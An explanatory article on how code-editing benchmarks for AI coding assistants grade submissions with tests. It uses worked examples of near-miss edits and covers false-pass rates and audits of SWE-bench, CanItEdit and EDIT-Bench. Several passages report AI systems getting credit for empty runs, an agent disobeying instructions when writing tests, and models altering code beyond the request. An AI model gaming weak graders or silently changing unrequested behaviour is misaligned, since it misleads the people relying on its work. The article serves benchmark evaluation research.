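# Benchmarks of AI coding assistants: how wrong edits that resemble correct ones pass the tests

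## How do tests decide whether a code edit is correct?

A code-editing benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI system changes existing code. Each task pairs some software with a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report or an instruction to add a feature. The AI system submits an edit, a program runs tests on the edited code, and the results determine whether the system gets credit. Leaderboards rank systems by their resolve rate, which is the share of tasks for which they get credit.

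Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor put a large language model inside a programmer's editor. People often ask them to edit code. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined a public dataset of chatbot conversations and found 4,188 that contained code. In 831 of them, about one in five, the user wanted existing code changed.

Tests make code edits easy to grade because nobody has to read the code. But a test checks only the behaviour its author thought to specify, so an edit can pass every test and still be wrong elsewhere.

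### Two forms of editing task

An editing task has four parts: the request, the original code, a reference edit and the hidden tests. The reference edit is a change that the benchmark's authors or the project's developers accept as correct. The tests are hidden from the AI system while it works. The grader runs them on the system's edit, called the submission, and does not compare its text with the reference edit, because different code can produce the same behaviour. The benchmark's authors use the reference edit mainly to check that at least one solution passes the tests.

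The smaller kind of task is a short instructed edit to one file. CanItEdit, a benchmark by Cassano and colleagues, has 105 such tasks, all in Python and written by hand by eight experienced programmers. In one, the request is to change a class that represents the cyclic group C4 (the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees) so that it represents C8. The reference edit renames the class, changes the size it returns from 4 to 8, and replaces the four angles with eight. Each task has a detailed and a terse version of the request, and the team checked that every test suite fails on the original code.

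Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EDIT-Bench*, instead collected requests from working programmers by releasing an extension for the VS Code editor and recording what its users asked for. A request can be as vague as "fix this", so the AI system also receives the file, the lines the user had highlighted and the position of the cursor. It solves a problem only if its edit passes every test. Because real requests don't come with tests, five programmers had to write them. The team judged around 470 requests interesting and challenging, but managed to build tests for only 109. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, searched more than 150 code benchmarks for ones that combine human-written editing instructions, tasks beyond bug fixing and grading by tests. They found only CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench.

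The larger kind of task covers a whole repository, meaning all the files of a software project. SWE-bench, the model for this kind of task, draws on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects. Users there report bugs or request features by opening issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers may merge. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Running the tests narrowed these to 2,294 tasks.

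Each pull request's changes to test files become the task's hidden tests, and its other changes become the reference edit. The issue text is the request, and the original code is the repository as it stood before the pull request, which has 438,000 lines on average. The reference edit is usually small, around 15 lines in a single function. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), later benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro have kept this format and made the tasks harder.

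Taking tasks from pull requests makes them realistic, but Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that the tests in a pull request serve to verify one particular change. Developers didn't design them to separate all possible correct edits from all possible wrong ones.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have screened. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions, whether the issue was too vague and whether valid solutions would fail the tests. A task was dropped if any of the three gave it a rating of 2 or more. These ratings, together with other flagged problems, removed 68.3% of the tasks.

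Both questions concern unfairness to the AI system. Annotators could report tests that are too easy to satisfy only in a free-text box for "other major issues". In one of OpenAI's examples of a good task, the function `kernS` in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the pull request added a test line checking that `kernS` now handles that expression. An annotator gave the tests the best possible mark, reasoning that they would cover all possible solutions. That was a fair answer to the question asked, but an edit that fixed this expression and mishandled a similar one would also pass the new test line.

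### How SWE-bench accepts or refuses a submission

When they built the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests twice, once on the original code with the new test files added and once more after applying the reference edit. Comparing the two runs gives the two lists that matter for grading:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference edit is in place. They stand for the request.
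- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They stand for the behaviour that the edit should leave alone.

Every task must have at least one fail-to-pass test. The grader ignores tests that fail after the reference edit, whether or not they passed before it.

To grade a submission, the grading program restores the original repository, installs the software, adds the hidden tests, applies the submission and runs the tests. Write F for the fail-to-pass list and P for the pass-to-pass list. Then the rule is:

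*the submission resolves the task if and only if every test in F and every test in P passes.*

A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. A submission scores zero if it cannot be applied to the code, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting. There is also no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a half-finished fix, a fix that breaks something else and an empty answer all count the same.

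Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so in a typical task only one test checks whether the edit does what the issue asked. The pass-to-pass tests are also limited. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, observe that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request modified, which may not cover everything a submission can affect.

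When the fail-to-pass tests pass, it means only that the edited code gave the expected results in the situations those tests set up. OpenAI's explanation of the rule, that "this means the edit solves the issue", is too strong if taken literally.

### False passes and false rejections

A test suite can make two mistakes about an edit. A false pass is a wrong edit that the tests accept, and a false rejection is a correct edit that they refuse. Each has a rate:

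*false-pass rate = wrong edits accepted ÷ all wrong edits*

*false-rejection rate = correct edits refused ÷ all correct edits*

Discrimination is how well a suite keeps both false passes and false rejections low. Yu and colleagues define "discriminative power" in the same way, and *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of competition programming, reports the complements of these rates, which are the share of correct solutions that pass and the share of incorrect ones that fail. Both rates are needed to describe a suite, because a suite can avoid all false passes by rejecting everything or all false rejections by accepting everything.

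If each test checks something the request requires, a correct edit will pass them all. But a wrong edit can pass too, because the tests try only a few inputs and the edit has to be right on all the others. If the suite contains an unfair test, a correct edit can also fail. This makes false passes easier to prove than false failures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that one wrong edit that passes is enough to expose a weak test, whereas an edit that fails may be wrong or correct, and someone has to check the request to find out which.

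The two errors push the resolve rate in opposite directions. Suppose a system's submissions are correct on a share *q* of the tasks, and the tests have false-pass rate *a* and false-rejection rate *b*. The benchmark will then report

*resolve rate = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.*

If 60% of edits are correct and the tests accept all of those plus 25% of the wrong ones, the reported figure is 70%. If the tests also reject one in six correct edits, the reported figure is exactly 60%, even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, found a similar effect when it regraded 1,890 programs after an audit had repaired its tasks and tests. The verdict changed from pass to fail for 83 programs and from fail to pass for 87, but the overall share of correct programs only moved from 91.0% to 91.2%. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the individual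 verdicts are right.

The share of wrong edits that pass the tests is different from the share of passing edits that are wrong, which depends on the AI system as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite passes 25% of wrong edits (its false-pass rate) and all correct ones. If a system submits 60 correct edits and 40 wrong ones, 70 pass, of which 10 (14%) are wrong. If a better system submits 92 correct edits and 8 wrong ones, 94 pass, of which 2 (about 2%) are wrong, assuming its mistakes are no harder to catch than the weaker system's. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which generates tests for programming problems, distinguishes the two measures by reporting precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

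### A worked example

Suppose the request is to make `top_n(scores, n)` return the `n` highest scores, highest first, without changing the input list. Here are the original code, the reference edit and three near-misses (wrong edits that closely resemble a correct one).

```python
# Original
return scores[:n]

# Reference edit
return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:n]

# Near miss A: sorts the caller's own list
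scores.sort(reverse=True)
return scores[:n]

# Near miss B: right scores, lowest first
return sorted(scores)[-n:]

# Near miss C: drops repeated scores
return sorted(set(scores), reverse=True)[:n]
```

In Python, `scores[:n]` takes the first `n` items of a list and `[-n:]` takes the last `n`. The function `sorted` builds a new list, while `.sort` rearranges the existing one, so after a call to A the caller finds the original list in a different order. Four tests are available:

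- T1: `[3,2,1]` with `n=2` gives `[3,2]`.
- T2: `[1,3,2]` with `n=2` gives `[3,2]`.
- T3: `[2,2,1]` with `n=2` gives `[2,2]`.
- T4: the list `[1,3,2]` is unchanged after the call.

| Version | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | fail: `[1,3]` | pass | pass |
| Reference edit | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| A (sorts in place) | pass | pass | pass | fail: list is now `[3,2,1]` |
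| B (lowest first) | fail: `[2,3]` | fail: `[2,3]` | pass | pass |
| C (drops repeats) | pass | pass | fail: `[2,1]` | pass |

T1 is a poor test to rely on because its input is already in descending order, so taking the first two items gives the right answer. The unchanged code, A and C all pass a suite containing only T1, so a system could get credit for returning the file untouched. T2 uses a shuffled list, and both the unchanged code and B fail it. A and C still pass because the list has no repeated scores and T2 doesn't check the list after the call.

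T4 catches A and T3 catches C, and both tests pass on the unchanged code. The original function returned the wrong scores, but it never modified its input and it handled repeats correctly. The edits introduced the faults that T3 and T4 detect. In SWE-bench's terms, T2 is the only fail-to-pass test here, and the other three are pass-to-pass.

At least one test in the suite must fail on the original code, but the others can pass. If a benchmark author removed every test that passes on the original code, only T2 would remain, and the suite would no longer catch A or C.

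A test suite can meet the fail-before/pass-after requirement and still accept near misses. T1 and T2 together meet it because they fail on the original code and pass on the reference edit, but two of the three near misses also pass both tests.

A, B and C each fail at least one of the four tests. B returns the scores in the wrong order, which can be fixed by reversing the result: `sorted(scores)[-n:][::-1]`. This version passes all four tests but is still wrong, because when `n` is 0 the slice `[-0:]` starts at the beginning of the list, and the function returns every score instead of none. Including this edit raises the suite's false-pass rate from 0 out of 3 to 1 out of 4, though the tests have not changed. Any measured false-pass rate therefore depends on which wrong edits somebody thought to try.

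Tests can just as easily reject a correct edit. The standard Python function call `heapq.nlargest(n, scores)` correctly fulfills the request. If a fifth test required `[3,2,1]` with `n=-1` to give `[3,2]`, the reference edit would happen to pass because of how Python slices lists, while the `heapq` version would return an empty list and fail. The request didn't specify how to handle negative values of `n`, so this would be a false rejection, and a fail-before/pass-after check would not reveal it.

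In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often test suites that fail before the reference edit and pass after it also judge other edits correctly. They had AI coding agents write test suites for 619 repository-level tasks, then ran each suite on the original code, the reference edit and a pool of other submissions. The pool averaged about 45 correct and 89 wrong submissions per task. The highest-ranked agent, running GPT-5.6-sol, wrote suites that failed before the reference edit and passed after it on 59.29% of the tasks. Its suites also judged every submission in the pool correctly on only 9.21% of the tasks. They rejected 88.57% of the wrong edits but accepted 50.20% of the correct ones.

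That standard is severe because one misjudged submission out of more than a hundred is enough to fail a task, and AI agents, not the project's developers, wrote the suites. The study also labels a submission correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, which can themselves be wrong. In one case, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The agent's test failed before the reference edit and passed after it. But the test did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a submission labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a submission labelled correct. The issue specifies neither the order nor the empty case, so the rejection looks like a real mistake, while the acceptance is open to argument.

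Researchers can find out what a test suite would miss by planting wrong edits in the code. Each version with a planted edit is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if every test passes. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) scores a suite by the fraction of mutants it kills, so a suite that kills one of three mutants scores one third. It leaves out any test that fails on the reference program, because a test that fails on everything would kill every mutant.

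Coverage is a simpler measure, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests execute. It shows whether the tests ran a piece of code, but gives little indication of whether they checked the result. The body of the reference version of `top_n` is a single line, so T1 alone gives it full coverage, yet A, C and the unedited code all pass T1.

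## Do the tests fail on the code before it is edited?

The simplest wrong submission is the original code, unchanged. The fail-before/pass-after check detects any test suite that this code would pass, such as a suite containing only T1 in the `top_n` example.

### Running the check

1. Restore the original code and install the software it needs.
2. Add the hidden tests and run them. At least one should fail.
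3. Apply the reference edit and change nothing else.
4. Run the same tests again. The ones that failed because of the missing edit should now pass.
5. Repeat both runs, and discard any test or task whose results vary.

If the suite still fails at step 4, the one edit that everyone accepts as correct does not pass. The cause may be a wrong test or just a broken installation.

Requiring a test that fails before the edit and passes after it removes many candidate tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, 11,407 pull requests looked usable before their tests were run. In a typical project, about half of these dropped out because a step in installing the project or running its tests failed. Others had no such test, leaving the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

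Step 5 is there because some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. Suppose a test passes with probability *p* whatever the code does. The chance that it fails before the edit and passes after it, purely by luck, is

*p(1 − p)* for one pair of runs, and *[p(1 − p)]ᵏ* for *k* pairs that all agree.

A test that randomly passes half the time has a 25% chance of failing before the edit and passing after it in one pair of runs, and about a 1.6% chance of doing so in three pairs in a row. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which applies the SWE-bench format to newer issues, repeats its validation and keeps only tasks whose results are the same every time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each. An empty edit failed every time on 138 of them, and the verdicts on the other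 two, both from SymPy, changed between runs.

Tests should fail before the reference edit and pass after it, but some published tasks don't meet this requirement when other researchers rerun them. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) took 293 Java tasks from two benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench and found that the tests for some of them passed both before and after the edit. 250 tasks remained after removing those that didn't meet the requirement and the duplicates of two tasks that appeared in both benchmarks. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that the builders of TDD-Bench Verified, a benchmark for systems that write tests, reran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and kept 449. They dropped tasks whose tests didn't meet the requirement or had zero coverage. Some may have been dropped because TDD-Bench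 Verified runs only the tests that the pull request added or changed, while SWE-bench runs the whole of each modified test file.

A reference edit that fails its own tests can be a more common fault than tests that don't fail on the original code. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which prepares tasks for training coding agents, rejected 2,345 tasks at this stage. In 1,652 of them, the reference edit did not make the designated tests pass. Another 391 had no usable failing test, either because the tests already passed on the original code or because the program could not find or identify any.

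*Arctic-SWE* also runs the check on single assertions, the individual comparisons inside a test. A test with ten assertions fails if any one of them does, so the usual check can accept a test even if the other nine hold on the original code. *Arctic-SWE* records which assertions fail on the original code and hold after the reference edit. If a programmer put the comparisons from T1 and T2 into one test of `top_n`, only the one from T2 would be recorded.

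### How Cassano and colleagues built CanItEdit

Cassano and colleagues wrote three kinds of task for CanItEdit, with 35 of each. Corrective edits fix errors, adaptive edits meet new requirements, and perfective edits improve what is already there. In one adaptive task, the original code plays tic-tac-toe between two strategies, and the request is for a strategy that beats the existing one. The tests check that the new strategy wins and that the class running the game is intact.

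For each task, a programmer wrote a short description for the team's lead to review, then the original code and the hidden tests, then the reference edit and the two instructions. The detailed instructions average 82 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the terse ones 36. For the C4 task, the detailed version lists all eight rotation angles, while the terse one names only the C8 group. The same tests grade the answers to both.

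An automated pipeline then required the suite to reach 100% line coverage, pass completely on the reference edit and fail at least one test on the original code. The lead also generated sample answers with a language model and looked at whether the passes and failures made sense. That manual step matters because the pipeline tries only one wrong submission, the unchanged file. The published CanItEdit dataset contains the original code, the reference edit and the tests for every task, so anyone can repeat the check. The EDIT-Bench paper reports no comparable validation.

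Even with full coverage of the reference edit, a submission can contain extra lines that the tests never run. Cassano and colleagues measure these with ExcessCode, which they define as

*ExcessCode = changed lines that the tests do not execute ÷ all changed lines.*

They average it over the submissions that pass, first within each task and then across tasks. If a submission adds ten lines to a 40-line program and the tests never reach two of them, its ExcessCode is 0.2. The code printed in the paper's appendix computes something else. It divides by the length of a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, which includes unchanged lines, so the same submission would score 2/50, or 0.04. (As printed, it would also crash, because Python cannot take the length of what the comparison function returns.)

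The published averages range from 0 to 2.79. A fraction of lines can't exceed 1, so these are presumably percentages. If so, the tests ran nearly all of the code in the submissions they passed, but the averages don't measure whether the tests checked what that code did.

### Credit for doing nothing

Several benchmarks of AI agents have given credit to agents that do nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that returned empty responses. In this benchmark, agents handle customer requests by looking up and changing records in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline part of the benchmark, compared with 35% for an agent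 built on GPT-4o.

The retail part is less vulnerable to this. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent could pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks in the successor, τ²-bench. In 24 of them, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. The grader gave full marks for doing nothing on 23 of those, because it also didn't require the agent's messages to include any particular information. On 33 other tasks, the grader rejected a run that did nothing but accepted at least one that skipped a required step or got a value slightly wrong.

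Checking that the tests fail before the agent acts would flag the tasks with impossible requests, because the database is already in its correct final state when those tasks start. But removing them would mean no longer testing whether an agent knows when to refuse. It is probably better to keep them and require evidence of the refusal, such as a message telling the customer which rule applies.

*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) also fails to distinguish a system that decides there is nothing to report from one that never answers. In this benchmark, AI systems search simulated medical data for promising drug targets. One of the simulated worlds contains no real targets, so a system earns 15 points there for naming none. The scoring program treats a missing submission as an empty one, and six of the eight runs that earned those points had made no submission.

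Null submissions do much worse where the task requires a visible change. Besides the SWE-bench Verified tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried null submissions on 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, and all 72 failed. In these tasks, an agent works in a command line and tests inspect the files it leaves behind.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested two more graders by planting errors in correct runs. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payment services, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. Some of the altered runs claimed success but wrote nothing, while others left out the last change, entered a wrong value or omitted a field. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 altered runs, and WorkArena's grader rejected 84 of 93. A separate inspection of the stored data showed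 that the other nine were correct, because the omitted field already held the requested value by default.

The two graders did worse when a run completed the request and then did something extra. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. Sending one of the requests twice still passed, because the tests match requests to people without counting them. Of 48 runs that repeated their last action, Abrich confirmed six as false passes. Another 33 passed, but in those the repetition added no changes that AppWorld counted. WorkArena's grader accepted all 36 valid runs that also filled in a field the request didn't mention. A script on the page records such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, and the record can be lost.

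Copies of the AppWorld tests with an added count caught the duplicates, rejecting all six bad runs and accepting the six matching correct ones. Abrich designed the planted errors after reading the graders' source code, so the figures don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes. But they show that a grader can reject every empty run and still miss damage, because empty runs cause no damage and so can't reveal whether the grader detects it.

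### A dummy program in place of the original

Some tasks have no original code to run the tests on. In *ProgramBench* (2026), Yang, Lieret and colleagues give an AI system a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and ask it to write a program that behaves the same way. An AI agent writes the tests by running the real program and recording what it does. The team discards every test that passes on a dummy program and any that the real program does not pass consistently.

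This rule is stricter than the usual check, which allows tests that pass before the edit, such as T3 and T4 for `top_n`. Those tests check that the edit preserves existing behaviour. A program written from scratch has no existing behaviour, so excluding such tests does no harm.

Running the tests on the dummy also reveals which ones check very little. For example, a test that checks only whether a program exits without an error will pass on a program that starts and immediately stops. Yang and colleagues searched automatically for such weak assertions and had the agent revise the flagged tests. Together with feedback from running the tests on the real program and the dummy, these revisions cut the average share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four leading models then scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on tests written without the feedback, but their ranking did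 not change.

### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

A test can fail on the original code without checking the requested behaviour at all. Suppose the request is to add a function `bottom_n` that returns the `n` lowest scores, and the suite has one test:

```python
from scores import bottom_n

def test_bottom_n():
    assert isinstance(bottom_n([3, 1, 2], 2), list)
```

The test fails on the original code because there is no `bottom_n` to import. It passes on the reference edit because the function returns a list, `[1, 2]`. A version that always returns an empty list also passes. The suite meets the fail-before/pass-after requirement, but that shows only that the edit added something named `bottom_n`.

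*SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds benchmark tasks automatically, uses the term "error2pass" for tests that could not run before the edit but pass after it. The system judged each run by its exit code, a number that shows whether a command succeeded. Of 1,030 pairs of runs before and after an edit, 778 went from failure to success. People who read the test reports found that in 60 of those 778 pairs, about 8%, the tests had not been able to run before the edit.

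One case came from attrs, a Python library for writing classes. The reference edit added a function, `to_bool`, and the updated test file imported it. On the original code, the import failed, so none of the tests in the file could run. After the reference edit, all 21 passed. A submission with a badly broken `to_bool` would also let the file load, and any of the 21 tests that don't use the function would then go from failing to passing. *SWE-Factory* recommends excluding these tasks, mainly because a correct submission would fail if it used a different name for the function.

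Benchmarks handle such errors differently. Jimenez and colleagues removed every task whose first run produced an `ImportError` or `AttributeError`, which Python typically raises when a module or name is missing. Taken literally, that rule would also remove a task whose reported bug is itself an `AttributeError`. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* counts an error before the edit as an ordinary failure. As a compromise, a benchmark could add an empty function with the right name to the original code and require the suite to fail on that version as well, much as ProgramBench does with its dummy.

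### Edits that should leave the outputs alone

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. If the original code works, every test of its outputs will pass both before and after the edit, so a test that fails before the edit has to measure something other than outputs.

CanItEdit tests the structure of the code. In one perfective task, the original code is a single function that formats text and image messages. The request is to replace it with an abstract class `Message`, two subclasses and a `MessageFactory` that creates the right kind of message. The tests check both the formatted messages and the relationships between the classes. The original code has none of these classes, so tests that use them fail because names are missing, as with `to_bool`. In this task, though, the request gives the names, and defining them is part of the edit.

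*RefactorBench* (2025) inspects the code's syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds when it reads a program. One of its tasks, in the server-management software Salt, replaces the misspelled constant `EX_CANTCREAT` with `EX_CANTCREATE`. Separate tests check that the new name exists, that the code uses it and that the old name is gone. One submission added the new constant to the list of exit codes but failed several of the other tests. Tests like these can fail before the edit for the right reason, but they don't show that the program still works, so a refactoring task also needs ordinary output tests that pass before and after the edit.

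Tests for a request to make code faster have to measure time or count operations. If the original takes two seconds and the reference edit takes half a second, a one-second limit fails the original and passes the reference edit. On a machine three times slower, the reference edit takes 1.5 seconds and also fails. The grader can avoid this by timing the original and the submission on the same machine and comparing the two, but must repeat the measurements because times vary from run to run.

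## Do the tests notice damage outside the requested change?

Some tests for a code edit check that the submission makes the requested change, and others check that everything else still works as it did. The fail-before/pass-after check covers only the first kind, so T2 alone would meet it in the `top_n` example. SWE-bench takes tests of the second kind from the project itself, but EDIT-Bench needed newly written tests of both kinds.

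Extra changes are worrying when they alter behaviour the request didn't mention. Renaming a local variable gives a reviewer more to read, but it isn't damage, because the program does the same thing and no test of its behaviour should fail.

### How EDIT-Bench got its requests and tests

For EDIT-Bench, Chi and colleagues released a VS Code extension that showed users edits from two models for each request. Its 458 users accepted 2,672 edits, just over 1,700 of them in Python or JavaScript. The team dropped near-duplicates, trivial requests and purely stylistic ones such as adding a comment, which left about 470 candidates for testing.

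The core set has 108 problems. GPT-4o translated them so that each exists in five languages, for a total of 540. (Chi and colleagues give 545 in the abstract of the conference version, which matches a core set of 109.) The translations repeat the same tasks, so a gap in one problem's tests can count five times in a score on the full set.

An early abstract of *EditBench* proposed that an AI agent generate the tests and people validate and revise them. But the agent often wrote tests that searched the source code for particular text, despite instructions not to. When the team graded models with tests written entirely by the agent, every model scored 0%. Five programmers then wrote the tests, a second programmer reviewed each suite, and the agent only installed packages and set up the test environments.

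Tests that match source text can both accept wrong edits and reject correct ones. For example, a test of `top_n` that checks for the text `sorted(` would accept near misses B and C and reject the correct `heapq.nlargest` version.

Under EDIT-Bench's standard prompt, the model must change only the highlighted section but output the entire file. In the requests the team collected, the median highlight was 138 tokens long, while a typical file had about 4,500. A model therefore has to reproduce thousands of tokens unchanged, and altering them lowers its score only if a test fails as a result.

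Chi and colleagues reported no check that the tests fail before a correct edit and pass after it. They also published no reference edits, so it is hard for others to measure how much of a correct solution's code the tests run.

### What the audit found

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench in April 2026. To measure EDIT-Bench's coverage, they needed edits that passed its tests. The benchmark publishes 40 models' scores on each problem, so they picked a model that had passed every test for a problem and reran it until it produced another passing edit. This gave them reference edits for 93 of the 108 problems. No model had solved the other 15, in most cases because of faults in the benchmark. Two of the 93 edits did not run successfully in the audit's test environment, leaving 91.

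The recovered edits count as correct only because they pass the tests, so some may be wrong. They still show which lines the tests run.

| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem, median | 13 | 4 |
| Tests per problem, mean | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Whole-file coverage, median | 100% | 40.0% |
| Whole-file coverage, mean | 99.8% | 48.7% |
| Coverage of edited lines, median | not reported | 85.7% |
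| Coverage of edited lines, mean | not reported | 64.9% |

For EDIT-Bench, the test counts include all 108 problems, while the coverage figures include only 91 of them. Fourteen problems have only one test. The mean coverage of edited lines is well below the median because some test suites run very little of the edit. The tests run none of the edited lines in 11 problems, and less than 75% of them in 39 of the 91 (43%).

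Whole-file coverage matters more for detecting damage outside the requested change. If the tests neither run a line nor read its text, changing that line can't affect the result as long as the file still loads. In the typical EDIT-Bench problem, the tests execute only 40% of the file's statements. Some of those may run only because the tests import the file, since Python executes the first line of each top-level function definition on import. CanItEdit's tests run nearly every line, so they would at least execute the damaged code, but the audit gives no figure for how often they would then fail.

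Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess the 39 suites that run less than 75% of the edited lines, using each request, the original code and the tests. One question was whether the tests would catch a submission that made the requested edit correctly but also changed code that should have stayed the same. In the model's assessment, 23 of the 39 suites (59%) would not. The audit gives no matching figure for the 52 suites with higher coverage. It also reports that 56% check only the edited code, but it applies that figure to "all tests" in one place and to suites in another.

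The language model also labelled the reason for the low coverage. In 35 of the 39 suites, it was the testing method:

- 16 suites inspect the source text or syntax tree instead of running the code.
- 14 check only the outcome of the edit.
- 5 rely heavily on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database.

The audit classifies low coverage in these 35 suites as deliberate and counts only the other four as inadequate. But at least 19 of the 23 suites that would miss changes elsewhere must be among the 35, because only four suites are outside that group. Low coverage can therefore have a sensible reason and still leave damage undetected.

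These labels are predictions from reading the tests. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge that it would be better to damage the surrounding code and rerun the suites, which nobody did. They checked the four inadequate suites by hand. They measured only statement coverage, so a line with a condition counts as covered even if the tests try just one of its outcomes.

Problem 104 has one of the four inadequate suites. The tests fail on the original file because an error stops it from loading, and they never call the methods that the edit repairs. In Problem 29, the test that would have run the edited function has the same name as a later test, so Python keeps the later one, which only checks that the function exists. The tests for Problem 52 read the source text and build their own data table instead of running the submission, so the broken original can still appear to pass.

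### Problem 1 and Problem 87

Problem 1 concerns a neural network. The requested edit adds dropout layers, which randomly switch off some of the network's values during training, and the tests count how many of these layers the model contains. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur point out that a submission could add the dropout correctly, change the kernel sizes of the network's convolution layers and still pass. (The kernel size is the width of the patch of an image that a layer examines at once.) A simplified version looks like this:

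```python
# Original
nn.Conv2d(3, 16, kernel_size=3, padding=1)

# Correct edit
nn.Conv2d(3, 16, kernel_size=3, padding=1),
nn.Dropout(0.5)

# Near miss: also changes the convolution
nn.Conv2d(3, 16, kernel_size=5, padding=2),
nn.Dropout(0.5)
```

Both edited versions contain one dropout layer, so a test that counts dropout layers passes on both. A test that compares each convolution layer's kernel size with its original value would catch the larger kernel. Like T3 and T4, it would pass on the original code. Higher coverage wouldn't help, because building the model already runs the altered line. Checking the output size wouldn't help either, because the extra padding makes up for the larger kernel.

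In Problem 87, the tests don't properly check even the requested change. The edit should vary the colour of some squares and add a boundary check that stops them from disappearing before the program has drawn its canvas. One test looks for a `fill` parameter, which sets a square's colour, but the original code already has one that is always blue. Another test moves a square, but only within the boundary. A submission that left every square blue and omitted the boundary check could pass both tests.

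Problem 87 needs tests of the new behaviour, with squares that should differ in colour and a move that reaches the boundary. Problem 1 already has a test of the new behaviour but also needs tests for the parts of the network that should stay the same.

### How often do models change more than was asked?

Weak tests of code outside the requested change matter because models sometimes alter that code. In one EDIT-Bench problem, where the request was to add a method called `save_table`, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that 5 of 12 leading models also removed the existing `print_table`.

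To measure how common extra changes are, researchers need to know how small the edit could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 correct Python functions, for example by changing `<` to `<=`. Undoing the planted change is therefore a known minimal fix, which never touches more than two lines and changes a single token in half the tasks.

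One function had an error on one line. To fix it, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling for missing values. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues measure the extra editing by subtracting the size of the minimal fix from the size of the model's edit:

*excess = d(submission, buggy code) − d(minimal fix, buggy code)*

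Here *d* is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. If the fix replaces one token in a 100-token function and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Among edits that passed the tests, the excess averaged 0.195 over 50 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.07 and GPT-5.5 about 0.30. Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the overall average by about a third, to 0.131, and the share of tasks solved rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

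A large edit can also be a valid alternative fix. In a blind check of 100 passing edits with high excess, a reviewer judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear.

Some of the extra changes alter what the program does. In one task, the original program wrote its processor measurements to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the program write a single JSON array, and the tests passed. Any other program that read the file line by line would probably break. GPT-5.5 was also used to label 8,195 passing edits from five leading models, and the published breakdown implies that about 19% changed outputs, side effects or how the function modifies its inputs. The estimate is rough because five models that labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

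*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs, and it reports edit precision, roughly the share of changed lines needed for the fix. It instructed every model to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex fixed 76.1% of the programs with single-line bugs, but its precision was only 39.7%. On a harder set with longer bugs, some in real repositories, the newer GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar pass rate, 85.1%, but a higher precision, 77.8%.

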